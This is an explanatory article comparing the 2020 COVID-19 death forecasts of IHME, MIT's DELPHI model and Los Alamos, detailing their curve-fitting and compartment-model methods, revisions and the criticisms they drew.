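# Comparing the COVID-19 death forecasts of IHME, MIT's DELPHI model and Los Alamos

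## The three groups and what they forecast

In the spring of 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 in the United States, three research groups published widely read forecasts of deaths from the disease. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a health statistics institute at the University of Washington in Seattle, published first, in late March. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed in early April with its DELPHI model, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a national defense laboratory in New Mexico, released a forecast the same month. All three groups forecast deaths state by state and revised their forecasts as new death counts came in. Several teams of researchers have since compared the forecasts with the deaths the states later reported. Their results depend a good deal on which forecasts they used, which version of a model those came from,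 and what each group had set out to forecast.

### Spring 2020

When IHME published its first forecast on 26 March, the US death toll had just passed 1,000 and the country had 68,000 confirmed infections, according to Medical Xpress's *US virus deaths may top 80,000 despite confinement* (2020). The infection count was unreliable because places short of tests kept them for the severely ill. That is one reason IHME preferred to work from deaths, according to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024). In New Mexico that April, officials assumed there were about five infected people for every confirmed case.

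Governors and hospitals had to decide about beds, ventilators and closures weeks ahead. Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York said on 24 March that he operated "on facts and on data and on numbers and on projections". Two months later he said of the early national experts, "They were all wrong." *A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation of forecasts for New York, quotes both remarks. Officials in Hawaii had to choose between converting hotel rooms and fitting out a convention center as extra hospital space. They had few or no epidemiologists to advise them and no other tool, so they turned to IHME's website, according to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*. Hawaii then had fewer than five deaths, and for states with so few, IHME used the ratio of hospital admissions to deaths from the seven US locations with the most cases.

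IHME built its forecast because the university's medical school, other hospital systems and state governments asked when COVID-19 would overwhelm them. On 26 March, IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020) estimated 81,000 US deaths over the next four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000, and projected that 41 states would run short of intensive care beds. Three days later Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus response coordinator, referred reporters to IHME's website and said a separate White House effort had arrived at the same numbers. IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model* (2020) reprints the exchange and describes the site as a hospital planning tool with daily updates.

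Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at MIT's business school, developed DELPHI with more than 25 doctoral and master's students, according to INFORMS's *MIT-Janssen's COVID-19 Forecast Model* (2021). The name stands for "Differential Equations Leads to Predictions of Hospitalizations and Infections". *From predictions to prescriptions* (Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues, 2020) dates the model to late March and shows projections from as early as 3 April, when the United States had between 200,000 and 300,000 cases. The group correctly projected 1.2 to 1.4 million cases by mid-May, though this doesn't show how well the model forecast deaths.

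The Los Alamos team had forecast seasonal flu, Ebola and mosquito-borne disease for about a decade. In 2019 its flu model beat those of more than 20 other teams in a competition run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and the team built its COVID-19 model from that one. The Associated Press (2020) reports that Los Alamos released its COVID-19 forecasts publicly on 5 April and updated them every Monday and Thursday, but Chin and colleagues have its forecasts for New York only from 16 April, eleven days after the last state went into lockdown. Both dates are too late for the forecasts to have informed New York's decisions in late March, when IHME's forecast was the only one of the three that was public.

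### Two names that mislead

MIT's DELPHI is unrelated to the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, which *Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a review of the early models, cites under that name. Both teams forecast COVID-19 in the United States and contributed to the same national archive. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds to the confusion by shortening MIT's model to "Delphi" in its charts. "The MIT forecast" is also ambiguous, because other MIT teams contributed to the archive.

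Los Alamos also had two teams. The one that forecast deaths appears in the archive as LANL-GrowthRate, and *COFFEE* (Castro, Fairchild and colleagues, 2021) later described its method under that new name. *Daily Forecasting of Regional Epidemics of Coronavirus Disease with Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports the second team's work, which used a different kind of model to make daily forecasts for the 15 most populous metropolitan areas. Those forecasts were of newly confirmed cases, so they aren't evidence of how well the laboratory forecast deaths.

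The CDC set up the archive, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, in early April 2020 with a research laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It gathered forecasts from many teams in one format so that officials could use them and researchers could compare them. For the first month, Hub staff copied forecasts from the teams' websites and converted them. From May, the teams had to submit their own. Any team could take part. By May 2022 the Hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Each week the Hub combined the latest submissions into one ensemble forecast, which the CDC published.

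The Hub's most useful feature for judging the forecasts is the time stamp on each file. It records when a forecast became public, so no group can revise an old number after the deaths are known.

### What a death forecast states

Suppose a state's health department has reported a total of 1,000 COVID-19 deaths by Saturday 2 May 2020, and 1,140 by Saturday 9 May. These totals are *cumulative deaths*. The difference, 140, is the number of *weekly deaths*, also called incident deaths. The Hub follows the CDC in counting weeks from Sunday to Saturday.

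If 150 people in a state die of COVID-19 in one week but ten of the records arrive late, that week's count is 140, and the ten are counted in a later week. The 140 are *reported deaths*, which is the figure forecasters try to predict.

Suppose that on Monday 11 May a group forecasts 120 deaths in a state for the week ending 16 May and 100 for the week after. Each of these numbers is a *point forecast*. The *horizon* is the time between the forecast and the date it is about, here one week and two weeks. If the state reports 150 deaths for the first week, the forecast was 30 too low, an error of 20% of the reported figure. If the group had forecast cumulative deaths instead, it would have predicted 1,260 against a reported 1,290, an error of 2.3%. Both forecasts are off by 30 deaths, so a small percentage error means little unless the reader knows which count it refers to.

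A careful group also gives a range. Alongside its forecast of 120, it might give a 95% *prediction interval* of 80 to 190, which contains the outcome of 150. If the intervals are well calibrated, about 19 in 20 outcomes should fall inside them over many forecasts. A hospital may want to staff for the upper end, 190, rather than for 120.

A forecast predicts what will happen, whatever governments and people do in the meantime, while a *projection* predicts what will happen if a certain condition holds. For example, a group might project that a state will have 90 deaths a week if its stay-at-home order stays in place and 200 if the governor lifts it. If the governor lifts the order and the state reports 190 deaths, that doesn't count against the projection of 90, which assumed the order would stay in place.

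Much of what the three groups published fell between unconditional forecasts and projections that depend on stated assumptions. IHME's first paper, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020), has "forecasting" in its title, but its estimates depended on every state without social distancing measures adopting them within a week and on all states keeping them throughout the epidemic. Los Alamos assumed that the effects of existing measures would continue. The Hub explicitly asked for unconditional forecasts, but Cramer, Ray and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (2022) that most teams still made assumptions about policy and behavior, whether stated or not.

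It seems right to score these numbers as forecasts, because officials read them as expected deaths and used them to plan beds. For that use, a wrong guess about policy does the same damage as a wrong guess about the virus. But the score covers the policy assumption as well as the model, so a sound model may score badly because its modelers wrongly predicted what a governor would do.

### Two ways to model an epidemic

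One way to forecast deaths is to fit a curve to past deaths. In a wave that rises and subsides, cumulative deaths climb slowly, then steeply, then level off. The modeler chooses a formula with that shape, adjusts its few constants until the curve closely matches the deaths so far, and extends the curve to forecast the coming weeks. IHME's first model worked like this. The approach needs no estimate of how many people carry the virus, which was an advantage when tests were scarce. Its weakness is that it allows for only one peak in daily deaths. Lin's team at Los Alamos also tried curve fitting, but gave it up after all 15 metropolitan areas it covered had been through more than one wave.

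The other way is to simulate transmission with a compartment model, which sorts the population into states and moves people between them. The simplest version has three: susceptible (*S*), infectious (*I*) and recovered (*R*), each a fraction of the population. With a transmission rate β and a recovery rate γ, the rules are

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I.$$

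Suppose an SIR model starts with a million people, 10,000 of them infectious and the rest susceptible, with a transmission rate β of 0.3 a day and a recovery rate γ of 0.1. Over one day, 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.01 of the population, or about 2,970 people, catch the virus, and 1,000 recover. The next day starts with 11,970 infectious people, and the model repeats the calculation. Growth slows as susceptible people run out, or sooner if the modeler lowers β to represent a lockdown. The model calculates deaths as a share of the infected. The common SEIR version adds an exposed state for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on.

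A compartment model can produce a second wave, but only if the modeler gets behavior roughly right. Many early SEIR models allowed for little or no change in behavior and projected millions of deaths in the United States and Europe. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* gives this as IHME's reason for starting with a curve-fitting model. IHME moved to a hybrid with an SEIR component during May 2020, so "the IHME model" refers to different models before and after that change. DELPHI was a compartment model from the start, with eleven compartments. The Los Alamos model is harder to classify. The team estimated how fast reported cases were growing, carried that growth rate forward, and forecast deaths as a changing fraction of recent cases.

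### What each group published

The table draws on the groups' 2020 papers and releases, the Associated Press report, and a list by Friedman and colleagues, who worked on IHME's forecasting team. The country counts come from that list and are for the model versions current in early 2021.

| Group | Quantities | Places | Length of forecast | Data on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHME | Daily and cumulative deaths; hospital beds, intensive care beds, ventilators; cases in later versions | US states from March; European Economic Area countries from April; 164 countries by early 2021 | Four months in the first release | Government and World Health Organization counts at first; Johns Hopkins University and government counts by early 2021 |
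| DELPHI (MIT) | Cumulative deaths; detected cases; hospitalizations | US states and Washington, DC; 159 countries by early 2021 | About six weeks in the earliest projections shown (3 April to mid-May); policy scenarios for New York to September | Counts from US counties, with one fit per state; Johns Hopkins by early 2021 |
| Los Alamos | Daily and cumulative deaths and cases | US states; 156 countries by early 2021 | One week and six weeks | Johns Hopkins |

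The entry for IHME's data is the least certain. In April, the institute said in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that it used daily confirmed deaths from government websites. Chin and colleagues, who studied New York, report that IHME trained its model on the *New York Times* count. Both may be true, for different weeks or different states. The difference matters because the public counts for New York disagreed, sometimes by a wide margin.

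The quantities each group forecast also determined which models a study could include. Chin and colleagues chose four models that gave daily deaths with 95% prediction intervals, including IHME and Los Alamos but not DELPHI.

No group's paper or release lists deaths by county among its regular forecasts. The closest are two narrower sets of county forecasts. Bertsimas and colleagues forecast ventilator demand, which helped the Hartford HealthCare system in Connecticut move machines between its hospitals. Los Alamos forecast cases in New Mexico, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LANL COVID Modeling Results 8.24.2021* (2021) uses those forecasts to estimate how many shelter rooms the state would need. The Hub accepted county forecasts only for cases, and accepted death forecasts by state, territory and nation. A county official in 2020 who wanted a death forecast had to start from a state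 figure and scale it down.

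## How IHME built its forecasts

For its first forecasts, IHME fitted a curve to each U.S. state's reported deaths and extended it over the next four months. To judge how soon social distancing would turn the curve downward, it looked at places whose epidemics were further along. In late March only Wuhan had been through a whole wave, so its experience shaped every state's forecast.

### Lining up the states

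IHME started with daily confirmed deaths for each state and for regions and provinces abroad. It divided each place's total deaths to date by its population to get a cumulative death rate, then adjusted the rate for age because COVID-19 kills old people far more often than young people. *Appendix B* (2020), the technical supplement to IHME's April paper, describes the method. To forecast deaths in Utah, for example, IHME calculated what the death rates in Lombardy and every other place in the data would have been with Utah's mix of ages. It repeated this for each state.

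Epidemics also began on different dates, so IHME set day zero for each place at the day its death rate passed 0.31 per million (e^−15). A state of ten million people passes this threshold with its fourth death. IHME chose it because death rates afterwards grew at more similar speeds across places than they did with other thresholds. In the March data, only 27 states had passed it. For each of the others, IHME estimated the time remaining from the state's case count, using how long other places had taken to go from that many cases to the threshold.

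### The curve

From day zero onward, IHME fitted each place's cumulative death rate with this formula, where *t* is the number of days since day zero:

$$D(t)=\frac{p}{2}\left(1+\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^{\alpha(t-\beta)}e^{-\tau^2}\,d\tau\right)$$

The integral multiplied by 2/√π is the Gaussian error function, which runs from −1 to 1, so *D* climbs in an S shape from 0 to *p*. The level *p* is the death rate at the end of the wave, and the slope α sets how fast the wave passes. The turning point β is the day when daily deaths peak, and is unrelated to the transmission rate β of a compartment model. The team first tried the more familiar logistic curve, which is also S-shaped, but dropped it because the error function fitted the data better.

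Daily deaths are the rate at which the cumulative curve climbs:

$$D'(t)=\frac{p\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-\alpha^2(t-\beta)^2}$$

This is a bell curve that peaks at *t* = β with a height of *p*α/√π. It depends on time only through (*t* − β)², so it gives the same number of deaths ten days after the peak as ten days before it. For any fitted values of the three constants, forecast deaths fall exactly as fast as they rose.

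### Borrowing from Wuhan

A week of deaths in one state isn't enough to estimate three constants, so IHME fitted many places together in a *mixed effects model*. In this model, each constant has an average shared by all places, and each place has its own departure from that average. A state's constants stay close to the average when it has little data and can move further away as it gets more.

IHME used social distancing as a *covariate*, an outside measurement that helps predict one of the constants. It counted the days between day zero and the adoption of four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home, and severely restricting travel. A day with one measure in force counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. For example, a state that spent five days with no measures, four with one and three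 with two before adopting a third has a count of 5 + 4 × 0.67 + 3 × 0.334, or about 8.7 days. IHME assumed that states that had not yet acted would do so within a week.

The team combined this count with how long deaths in Wuhan had kept accelerating after its lockdown, and rescaled the resulting covariate so that Wuhan's value was 1. If the covariate sets the turning point, a state with a value of 1.2 should take 20% longer than Wuhan to go from day zero to its peak, other things being equal. In March, IHME also ran a second type of model, in which the covariate set the level instead, and combined the two. It acknowledged at the time that the weights for one, two or three measures were arbitrary, and that it had assumed three measures would be enough to follow a path like Wuhan's. Wuhan had adopted all four within six days.

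The team fitted each type of model twice. In the short-range fit, the estimated effect of distancing could differ substantially from Wuhan's, based on the state's data. The long-range fit gave Wuhan's data more weight. The forecast began close to the short-range fit and moved steadily toward the long-range one, so the deaths forecast for the next week mostly continued the state's recent trend, while the date and size of the peak depended more on Wuhan's data.

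IHME's range reflected uncertainty in the estimates of the shared averages and variation among individual places around those averages. The second source was much larger. The team drew many random versions of each state's curve and added them across states to get a national range of 38,242 to 162,106 deaths around the central figure of 81,114. The range did not account for the possibility that the bell curve was the wrong shape.

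Finally, a simulation estimated the number of hospital patients from the forecast deaths, using admissions per death and typical lengths of stay. IHME expected the country to be short of about 64,000 beds, 17,000 of them in intensive care, at the peak in the second week of April.

### From peak to tail

A single curve for the whole country shows what the formula implies. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) gives the peak of the March forecast as 2,271 deaths on 15 April. Take a peak of 2,300 a day and a slope α of 0.05 per day. Since the peak is *p*α/√π, the total is

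$$p=\frac{2{,}300\times\sqrt{\pi}}{0.05}\approx 81{,}500,$$

which is very close to IHME's 81,114. The daily deaths after the peak are as follows.

| Days after peak | Date | Deaths a day on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 April | 2,300 |
| 10 | 25 April | 1,791 |
| 20 | 5 May | 846 |
| 30 | 15 May | 242 |
| 40 | 25 May | 42 |
| 47 | 1 June | 9 |

IHME's forecast was a sum of state curves that peaked at different times, so a single national curve only approximates it. The single curve fits poorly during the rise, giving about 6,400 deaths by 26 March, when the country had reported about 1,000. It fits the decline much better, with daily deaths falling below ten on 1 June, and IHME expected that to happen between 31 May and 6 June.

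The United States recorded its 100,000th COVID-19 death on Tuesday 26 May, according to International Business Times. By 5 June the total was about 110,000, according to Avian Flu Diary (2020), a blog on infectious disease. That is roughly 1,000 deaths a day over a period when the forecast curve showed 42 or fewer a day.

The forecast peak was close to right. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the model, put the highest reported daily figure at 2,216, on 16 April. The error was in the decline. A compartment model shows why a fall should be slower than a rise. With a transmission rate of 0.3 a day and a recovery rate of 0.1, infections at first grow by about 20% a day. If a lockdown cuts the transmission rate to 0.08, infections shrink by only 2% a day. The speed of the fall depends on how well the lockdown works, and a forecaster can learn very little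 about that from the speed of the rise.

### Changes in April

Aleksandr Aravkin, a mathematician on the IHME team, wrote that many peaks did not follow the classic bell curve because some were wider and some were lopsided (Aravkin (2020) covers the forecasts up to the end of April). For states with at least 18 days of data, the team made 13 copies of the fitted bell curve, with peaks two days apart, from 12 days before the original peak to 12 days after. It gave each copy a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted sum matched the reported deaths. The sum can have a flat top or a longer tail on one side.

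But the tail's length was limited because the latest copy peaks 12 days after the original. Even a copy of the national example shifted by those 12 days would have fallen to about 320 deaths a day by 25 May, a third of what the country was reporting.

The team also reduced its dependence on Wuhan. By 14 April it counted 13 places as past their peak, including six Italian regions, four Spanish ones and two counties in Washington State. It replaced the arbitrary weights with ones based on how much each measure had reduced movement, as recorded by mobile phones. Data from three companies gave three quite different sets of weights. A full stay-at-home order, for example, had a weight of 0.30 in Google's data and 0.48 in SafeGraph's. IHME ran the model with each set and combined the results. It assumed that states would adopt the remaining measures within three weeks instead of one. It also used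 hospital admissions to estimate deaths eight days ahead, because patients who died did so about eight days after admission.

On 5 April IHME also changed how it calculated its forecast ranges. It refitted the model to earlier data, measured the errors in the resulting forecasts, and used those errors to set the width of new ranges. Aravkin reports that the errors were larger for forecasts further ahead and smaller when the model had more days of data.

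With these changes, IHME forecast 60,308 US deaths through the end of July, with a range of 34,063 to 140,381, in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*. Johns Hopkins University had counted more than 68,000 by 4 May, according to the technology news site GeekWire.

### The dispute over the method

On 14 April, the epidemiologists and biostatisticians Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) published a critique, *Caution Warranted*, in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They agreed with IHME that hospitals might run short of beds and that death counts are generally more reliable than case counts, but objected mainly that the projections came from "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". They compared it with Farr's law, a nineteenth-century rule that epidemics rise and fall along a bell curve, and pointed out that early data fit many such curves, with very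 different totals.

If a state is reporting 85 deaths a day and the number is growing by about 10% a day, a curve with a slope of 0.05 fits, with a peak 20 days away and about 8,200 deaths in all. A curve with a slope of 0.04 also fits, with a peak 31 days away and about 18,000 deaths. Ten days earlier, the first curve has 24 deaths a day and the second 27, a difference that a late batch of death certificates could hide. The state's own deaths are not enough to choose between the curves, and IHME's March model relied largely on data from Wuhan to do so.

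Jewell and colleagues doubted that Wuhan and other places that had peaked early were good guides to the course of deaths in US states. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early. IHME's method let states differ in when they acted, but it assumed that a given measure would have much the same effect everywhere and that the measures would stay in force. Jewell and colleagues also objected to the data. Italy, for example, counted only deaths in hospital, and reporting delays make the early part of a curve look flatter than it is. They concluded that the model might be reliable only for short-term projections.

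Researchers quoted that week by the health news site STAT, in a story KQED republished as *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, were harsher. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard said most people in his field did not think the model well suited to projecting deaths. He worried that its projections might be too low, and the March forecast did turn out far too low. Ruth Etzioni of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center said the constant revisions showed that the model was unreliable. She also worried that the forecasts had been too high, and that people would credit the government's response for the difference between forecast and actual deaths. Sally Cripps, a statistician at the University of Sydney, said the next day's deaths usually fell outside the model's 95% ranges.

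Critics most often cited New York as an example of the forecasts' instability. On 27 March IHME forecast 10,243 deaths there, with a range of 5,167 to 26,444, and three days later it forecast 15,546. Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, replied that such changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted", and that the team had begun to use a moving average of daily deaths instead of single days' figures. The March revision did fall within the first forecast's range. But on 4 May IHME (2020) forecast 32,132 deaths for New York, with a range of 29,248 to 37,136, entirely above the March ranges. Some of that rise may have come from the data. Featherstone, Maddock and Featherstone (2020) note in *Analysis of the IHME COVID 19 Forecasting Model* that a change in the definition of a COVID-19 death had affected the projections.

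IHME defended its forecasts more fully on 20 May, after its projection of total US deaths had nearly doubled. *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020) explains that IHME built its first model to forecast when hospitals would be busiest, not to predict the end of the pandemic. In it, Emmanuela Gakidou, one of the lead modelers, attributes the increase mainly to states not keeping strict social distancing through the end of May, which IHME had assumed they would do. The philosophy paper *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) similarly argues that critics misread a conditional projection as a forecast.

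The first point is fair, since the model did put the national peak close to the right day. The second, about reopening, explains less than IHME claimed. In the list kept by Featherstone and colleagues, the first stay-at-home order to end was Alaska's, on 24 April, and most of the others ended in May. People who die of COVID-19 generally die weeks after catching it, so the deaths that took the count past 60,308 by 4 May came almost entirely from infections under lockdown. In its notes on the 4 May release, reposted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Modeling* (2020), IHME attributed part of the increase to its new way of modeling deaths, which gave longer peaks and slower declines. Reopening mattered for the summer, but the bell-curve model was already failing in April.

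### The hybrid model of 4 May

On 4 May IHME joined its curve-fit model to an SEIR compartment model. According to *The IHME COVID-19 Model* (Murray 2020), a set of slides by the institute's director, the curve-fit model estimated deaths up to the present and for the next eight days, and the SEIR model forecast deaths from the ninth day.

The second stage started by working backward from deaths to infections. Suppose that one infected person in 150 dies, typically about three weeks after infection. Ten deaths today then imply about 1,500 infections three weeks ago. IHME's actual calculation used death rates by age and a range of delays. The team fitted an SEIR model to the resulting estimate of daily infections in each state, letting the transmission rate change over time. It then looked for outside measurements that rose and fell with the transmission rate, and in May it used mobility, testing,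 temperature and population density. IHME forecast the ones that would change, calculated future transmission from all four, and ran the SEIR model forward to get infections and deaths.

The hybrid model fixed the most serious fault of the curve-fit model, in which deaths could only fall after the peak. In the hybrid, deaths decline slowly if transmission is only just low enough for them to fall, and rise again if people start to move around more. The first hybrid forecast reflected the easing of restrictions that IHME expected in 31 states by 11 May. On 10 May, IHME said in *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* that it was forecasting slower declines after the peak but no return to exponential growth. It also estimated that each extra degree Celsius lowered transmission by 2% to 3%.

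IHME's revisions also added assumptions to its model. Featherstone and colleagues, agricultural economists at Kansas State University who tracked each release, listed changes that included heavier smoothing of the death data, the addition of cases and hospital admissions, and a correction for testing in which cases rise by 22% when tests double. They asked whether the extra variables would improve forecasts or only make the model fit the past better. Modelers can answer that only by checking forecasts against later deaths.

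The hybrid still had weaknesses. Its first eight days came from the bell curve, and Murray acknowledged in his slides that it had trouble with erratic data and small epidemics. When a state has only one or two deaths a day, a bell curve fitted to them mostly reflects noise.

### The spline version of 29 May

On 29 May IHME replaced the bell curve with a *spline*, a flexible line made of short pieces joined smoothly, which has no fixed overall shape. According to Featherstone and colleagues, the team fitted it to the relationship between the logarithm of cumulative deaths and the logarithm of cumulative cases. Because changes in cases come before changes in deaths, the team could use recent cases to predict the next days' deaths. It then fitted a second spline through the reported and predicted daily deaths together, and drew 1,000 random versions to represent the uncertainty. The SEIR stage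 stayed the same, but the team added mask use, contact between people and the seasonal pattern of pneumonia to the outside measurements.

Using case counts helped mainly in places with few deaths. A state with 20 deaths may have 1,000 cases, which show the trend much more steadily. The spline could also follow the recent data whatever its shape, without adding a peak if there hadn't been one. But the forecast now depended on case counts, which IHME had avoided in March because tests were scarce. Murray's slides include a correction for trends in testing.

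The change in method shifted some states' forecasts substantially. Featherstone and colleagues compared each release with IHME's original forecast. Between the 18 May and 29 May releases, Arizona's forecast fell from 283% above the original to 65% above, while California's rose from 59% above to 201% above. The national total moved much less, from 75% above to 65% above, because the changes in different states largely canceled out. New data arrived between the two dates, so the method can't account for all of the movement.

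IHME switched from the hybrid to the spline version at different times in different places. Friedman and colleagues date the last hybrid forecast to 26 May and the spline version to 29 May, but Murray's slides of 3 June still list the hybrid as current and the new version as due in "some locations" that week. A forecast labeled "IHME, early June" may therefore come from either model, depending on the place. IHME kept the spline and SEIR design, and its state projections from September 2020 to February 2021, published as *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (2021), used an SEIR model driven by pneumonia season, mobility, testing and masks.

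### How officials used the forecasts

According to Murray's slides, the White House used the model to inform the nationwide social distancing measures and had since been in touch with IHME daily about the projections. This is IHME's own account, but STAT's reporting supports the first claim and adds that by mid-April the projections were reportedly shaping the administration's thinking about when to reopen. Quartz described the model as apparently one of the administration's main sources for deciding when to lift restrictions and when to send emergency equipment. Planning equipment deliveries was much closer to what IHME had built the model for. Deciding when to lift restrictions required a forecast of what would happen without them, which the curve-fit model could not provide because it assumed they would stay in place.

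According to Murray, the European Union relied on IHME's forecasts to match ventilators, protective equipment and test kits to its members' needs. But the Washington Free Beacon's *A Popular COVID-19 Model Just Got Rosier* reported in April that many state and local leaders in the United States had doubts about the model.

IHME could not have had all the influence in New York that people have attributed to it. Governor Cuomo said on 24 March that he worked from projections, two days before IHME published its first forecast, so he must have been using other figures. From the end of March, the state's hospital planners could use IHME's numbers. Murray advised planners to prepare for the upper end of the forecast range, and between 27 and 30 March the upper end for New York's deaths fell by about 4,000 while the central forecast rose by half.

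## How MIT's DELPHI model worked

The MIT team also fitted a curve, but its curve described how fast the virus was spreading. A compartment model then used that rate to calculate cases and deaths. Because the curve didn't fix the shape of the death count, deaths in DELPHI could fall more slowly than they had risen, which IHME's first model ruled out. *Forecasting COVID-19 and Analyzing the Effect of Government Interventions* (Li, Tazi Bouardi and colleagues, 2020) describes the spring version, which the team fitted separately to each of 167 countries, provinces and US states.

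### From infection to recovery or death

A susceptible person who catches the virus moves into the exposed state. Half of exposed people become infectious within five days, and half of infectious people leave the infectious state within two more days. People who have left it infect nobody, because DELPHI assumes that everyone who falls ill isolates at that point, whether or not they test positive.

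Three fixed splits determine where infected people go next. Of 1,000 infected people, testing detects 20%, or 200, and 15% of those 200 go to hospital while the rest stay at home. The model also immediately divides each group into people who will recover and people who will die, which makes six states in all. If the share who die is 10%, 100 of the 1,000 people are in the states that lead to death.

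| Group | People | Will recover | Will die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected, at home | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Detected, at home | 170 | 153 | 17 |
| Detected, in hospital | 30 | 27 | 3 |

The model has eleven states, which are these six plus susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered and deceased. Among people who survive, half of those at home recover within 10 days, and half of those in hospital recover within 15.

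The table shows two odd features of the model. The same share of people die in every group, so a person with an undetected infection is as likely to die as a hospital patient, and most of the detected deaths happen at home. The model also has four undetected deaths for every detected one. Neither feature does much harm to a forecast of reported deaths, which counts only the detected deaths, 20 in this example. In effect, the 10% is the ratio of reported deaths to reported cases once every case has ended in recovery or death. But using the total in the model's deceased state as the forecast of reported deaths would give a number five times too high.

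### Why the model separates deaths early

Many compartment models let infectious people leave for recovery at a rate ν and for death at a rate τ. The share who die is then

$$\frac{\tau}{\nu+\tau}.$$

If survivors are discharged at a rate ν of 0.09 a day and patients die at a rate τ of 0.01 a day, 10% die. If hospitals learn to discharge survivors twice as fast, ν rises to 0.18 and the share who die drops to about 5%, even though no more patients have survived. Li and colleagues make this argument in their supplement, but they give the share who die as ν/(ν+τ). This looks like a slip, since that formula gives the share who recover.

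DELPHI sorts people into future survivors and future deaths as soon as they leave the infectious state. The parameter μ sets how many die, and τ sets how quickly. A higher μ raises the death curve relative to the case curve, while a lower τ delays it. Because the two parameters affect the data differently, the team could fit one model to cases and deaths together.

### The response curve

New infections depend on contact between the susceptible share of the population, *S*, and the infectious share, *I*:

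$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\alpha\,\gamma(t)\,S\,I.$$

This is the infection rule of the simple SIR model with different letters. The constant α is an infection rate, and γ(*t*) is a multiplier that changes from day to day as governments impose restrictions and people change their behavior. (In the SIR model earlier, γ was the recovery rate.) The team gave the multiplier this form:

$$\gamma(t)=1+\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{-(t-t_0)}{k}\right)$$

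The arctangent runs from −π/2 to π/2, so the multiplier lies between 0 and 2, and the minus sign makes it fall over time. The multiplier is 1 on the turning day *t*₀, and the time scale *k* sets how fast it falls. If *k* = 10 days, then ten days after the turning day the arctangent is arctan(−1) = −π/4, and the multiplier is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Li and colleagues describe *k* as the strength of the response, but a larger *k* means a slower fall.

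The next table continues the example with an infection rate α of 0.5 a day. People leave the infectious state at a rate of (log 2)/2, or about 0.35 a day, so they spend 2.9 days in it on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, each infectious person infects 2.9 × α × γ(*t*) others.

| Days from turning day | Multiplier γ(*t*) | People infected by each infectious person |
|---|---|---|
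| −30 | 1.80 | 2.6 |
| −10 | 1.50 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 0.11 | 0.2 |

The epidemic is still growing on the turning day. In this example it starts to shrink about five days later, when the last column passes 1. α is the infection rate on the turning day, although Li and colleagues call it the baseline infection rate. The rate at the start of the epidemic is nearly twice as high.

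The team chose the arctangent to represent three phases. At first people hear about the virus but change little, then policies take full effect and transmission drops sharply, and finally further measures help less and less. The team fitted the curve to data on the epidemic, without using information about which orders governors signed or when, so it also reflects people who stayed home before any order and people who ignored one. In a separate analysis, the team later compared the fitted curves with policy records to estimate what each kind of restriction had achieved.

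A serious limit of the spring version is that its multiplier can only fall, so the forecast always assumes the response will get a little stronger. A state that reopened would break that assumption, much as it would have broken IHME's.

### What the team fixed and what it fitted

With only a few weeks of data for most areas, the team kept the number of fitted constants small. It fixed six quantities from a review of more than 190 clinical papers on COVID-19:

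- the median times of two days to detection, five days of incubation, ten days to recovery at home and 15 days to recovery in hospital;
- the 20% of infections detected and the 15% of detected cases hospitalized.

DELPHI fitted seven parameters for each area. Five were introduced above: the infection rate α, the turning day *t*₀, the time scale *k*, the share who die μ and the death rate τ. The other two set how many people were exposed and how many were infectious on the first day of the data. Each area's data began once it had reported more than 100 cases, which excluded small outbreaks that never became epidemics.

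Fitting means choosing the seven values that bring the model's totals closest to the reported ones. Let *DT* be cumulative detected cases and *DD* cumulative detected deaths, with a tilde for the model's figures. For *T* days of data, the team minimized

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\big(\widetilde{DT}(t)-DT(t)\big)^2+\lambda^2\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\big(\widetilde{DD}(t)-DD(t)\big)^2.$$

The factor *t* makes an error on day 60 count twice as much as an equal error on day 30. Li and colleagues reasoned that recent errors are more likely to carry over into the forecast. But a late batch of death records that arrives in the last few days also affects the fit more than it would with equal weights.

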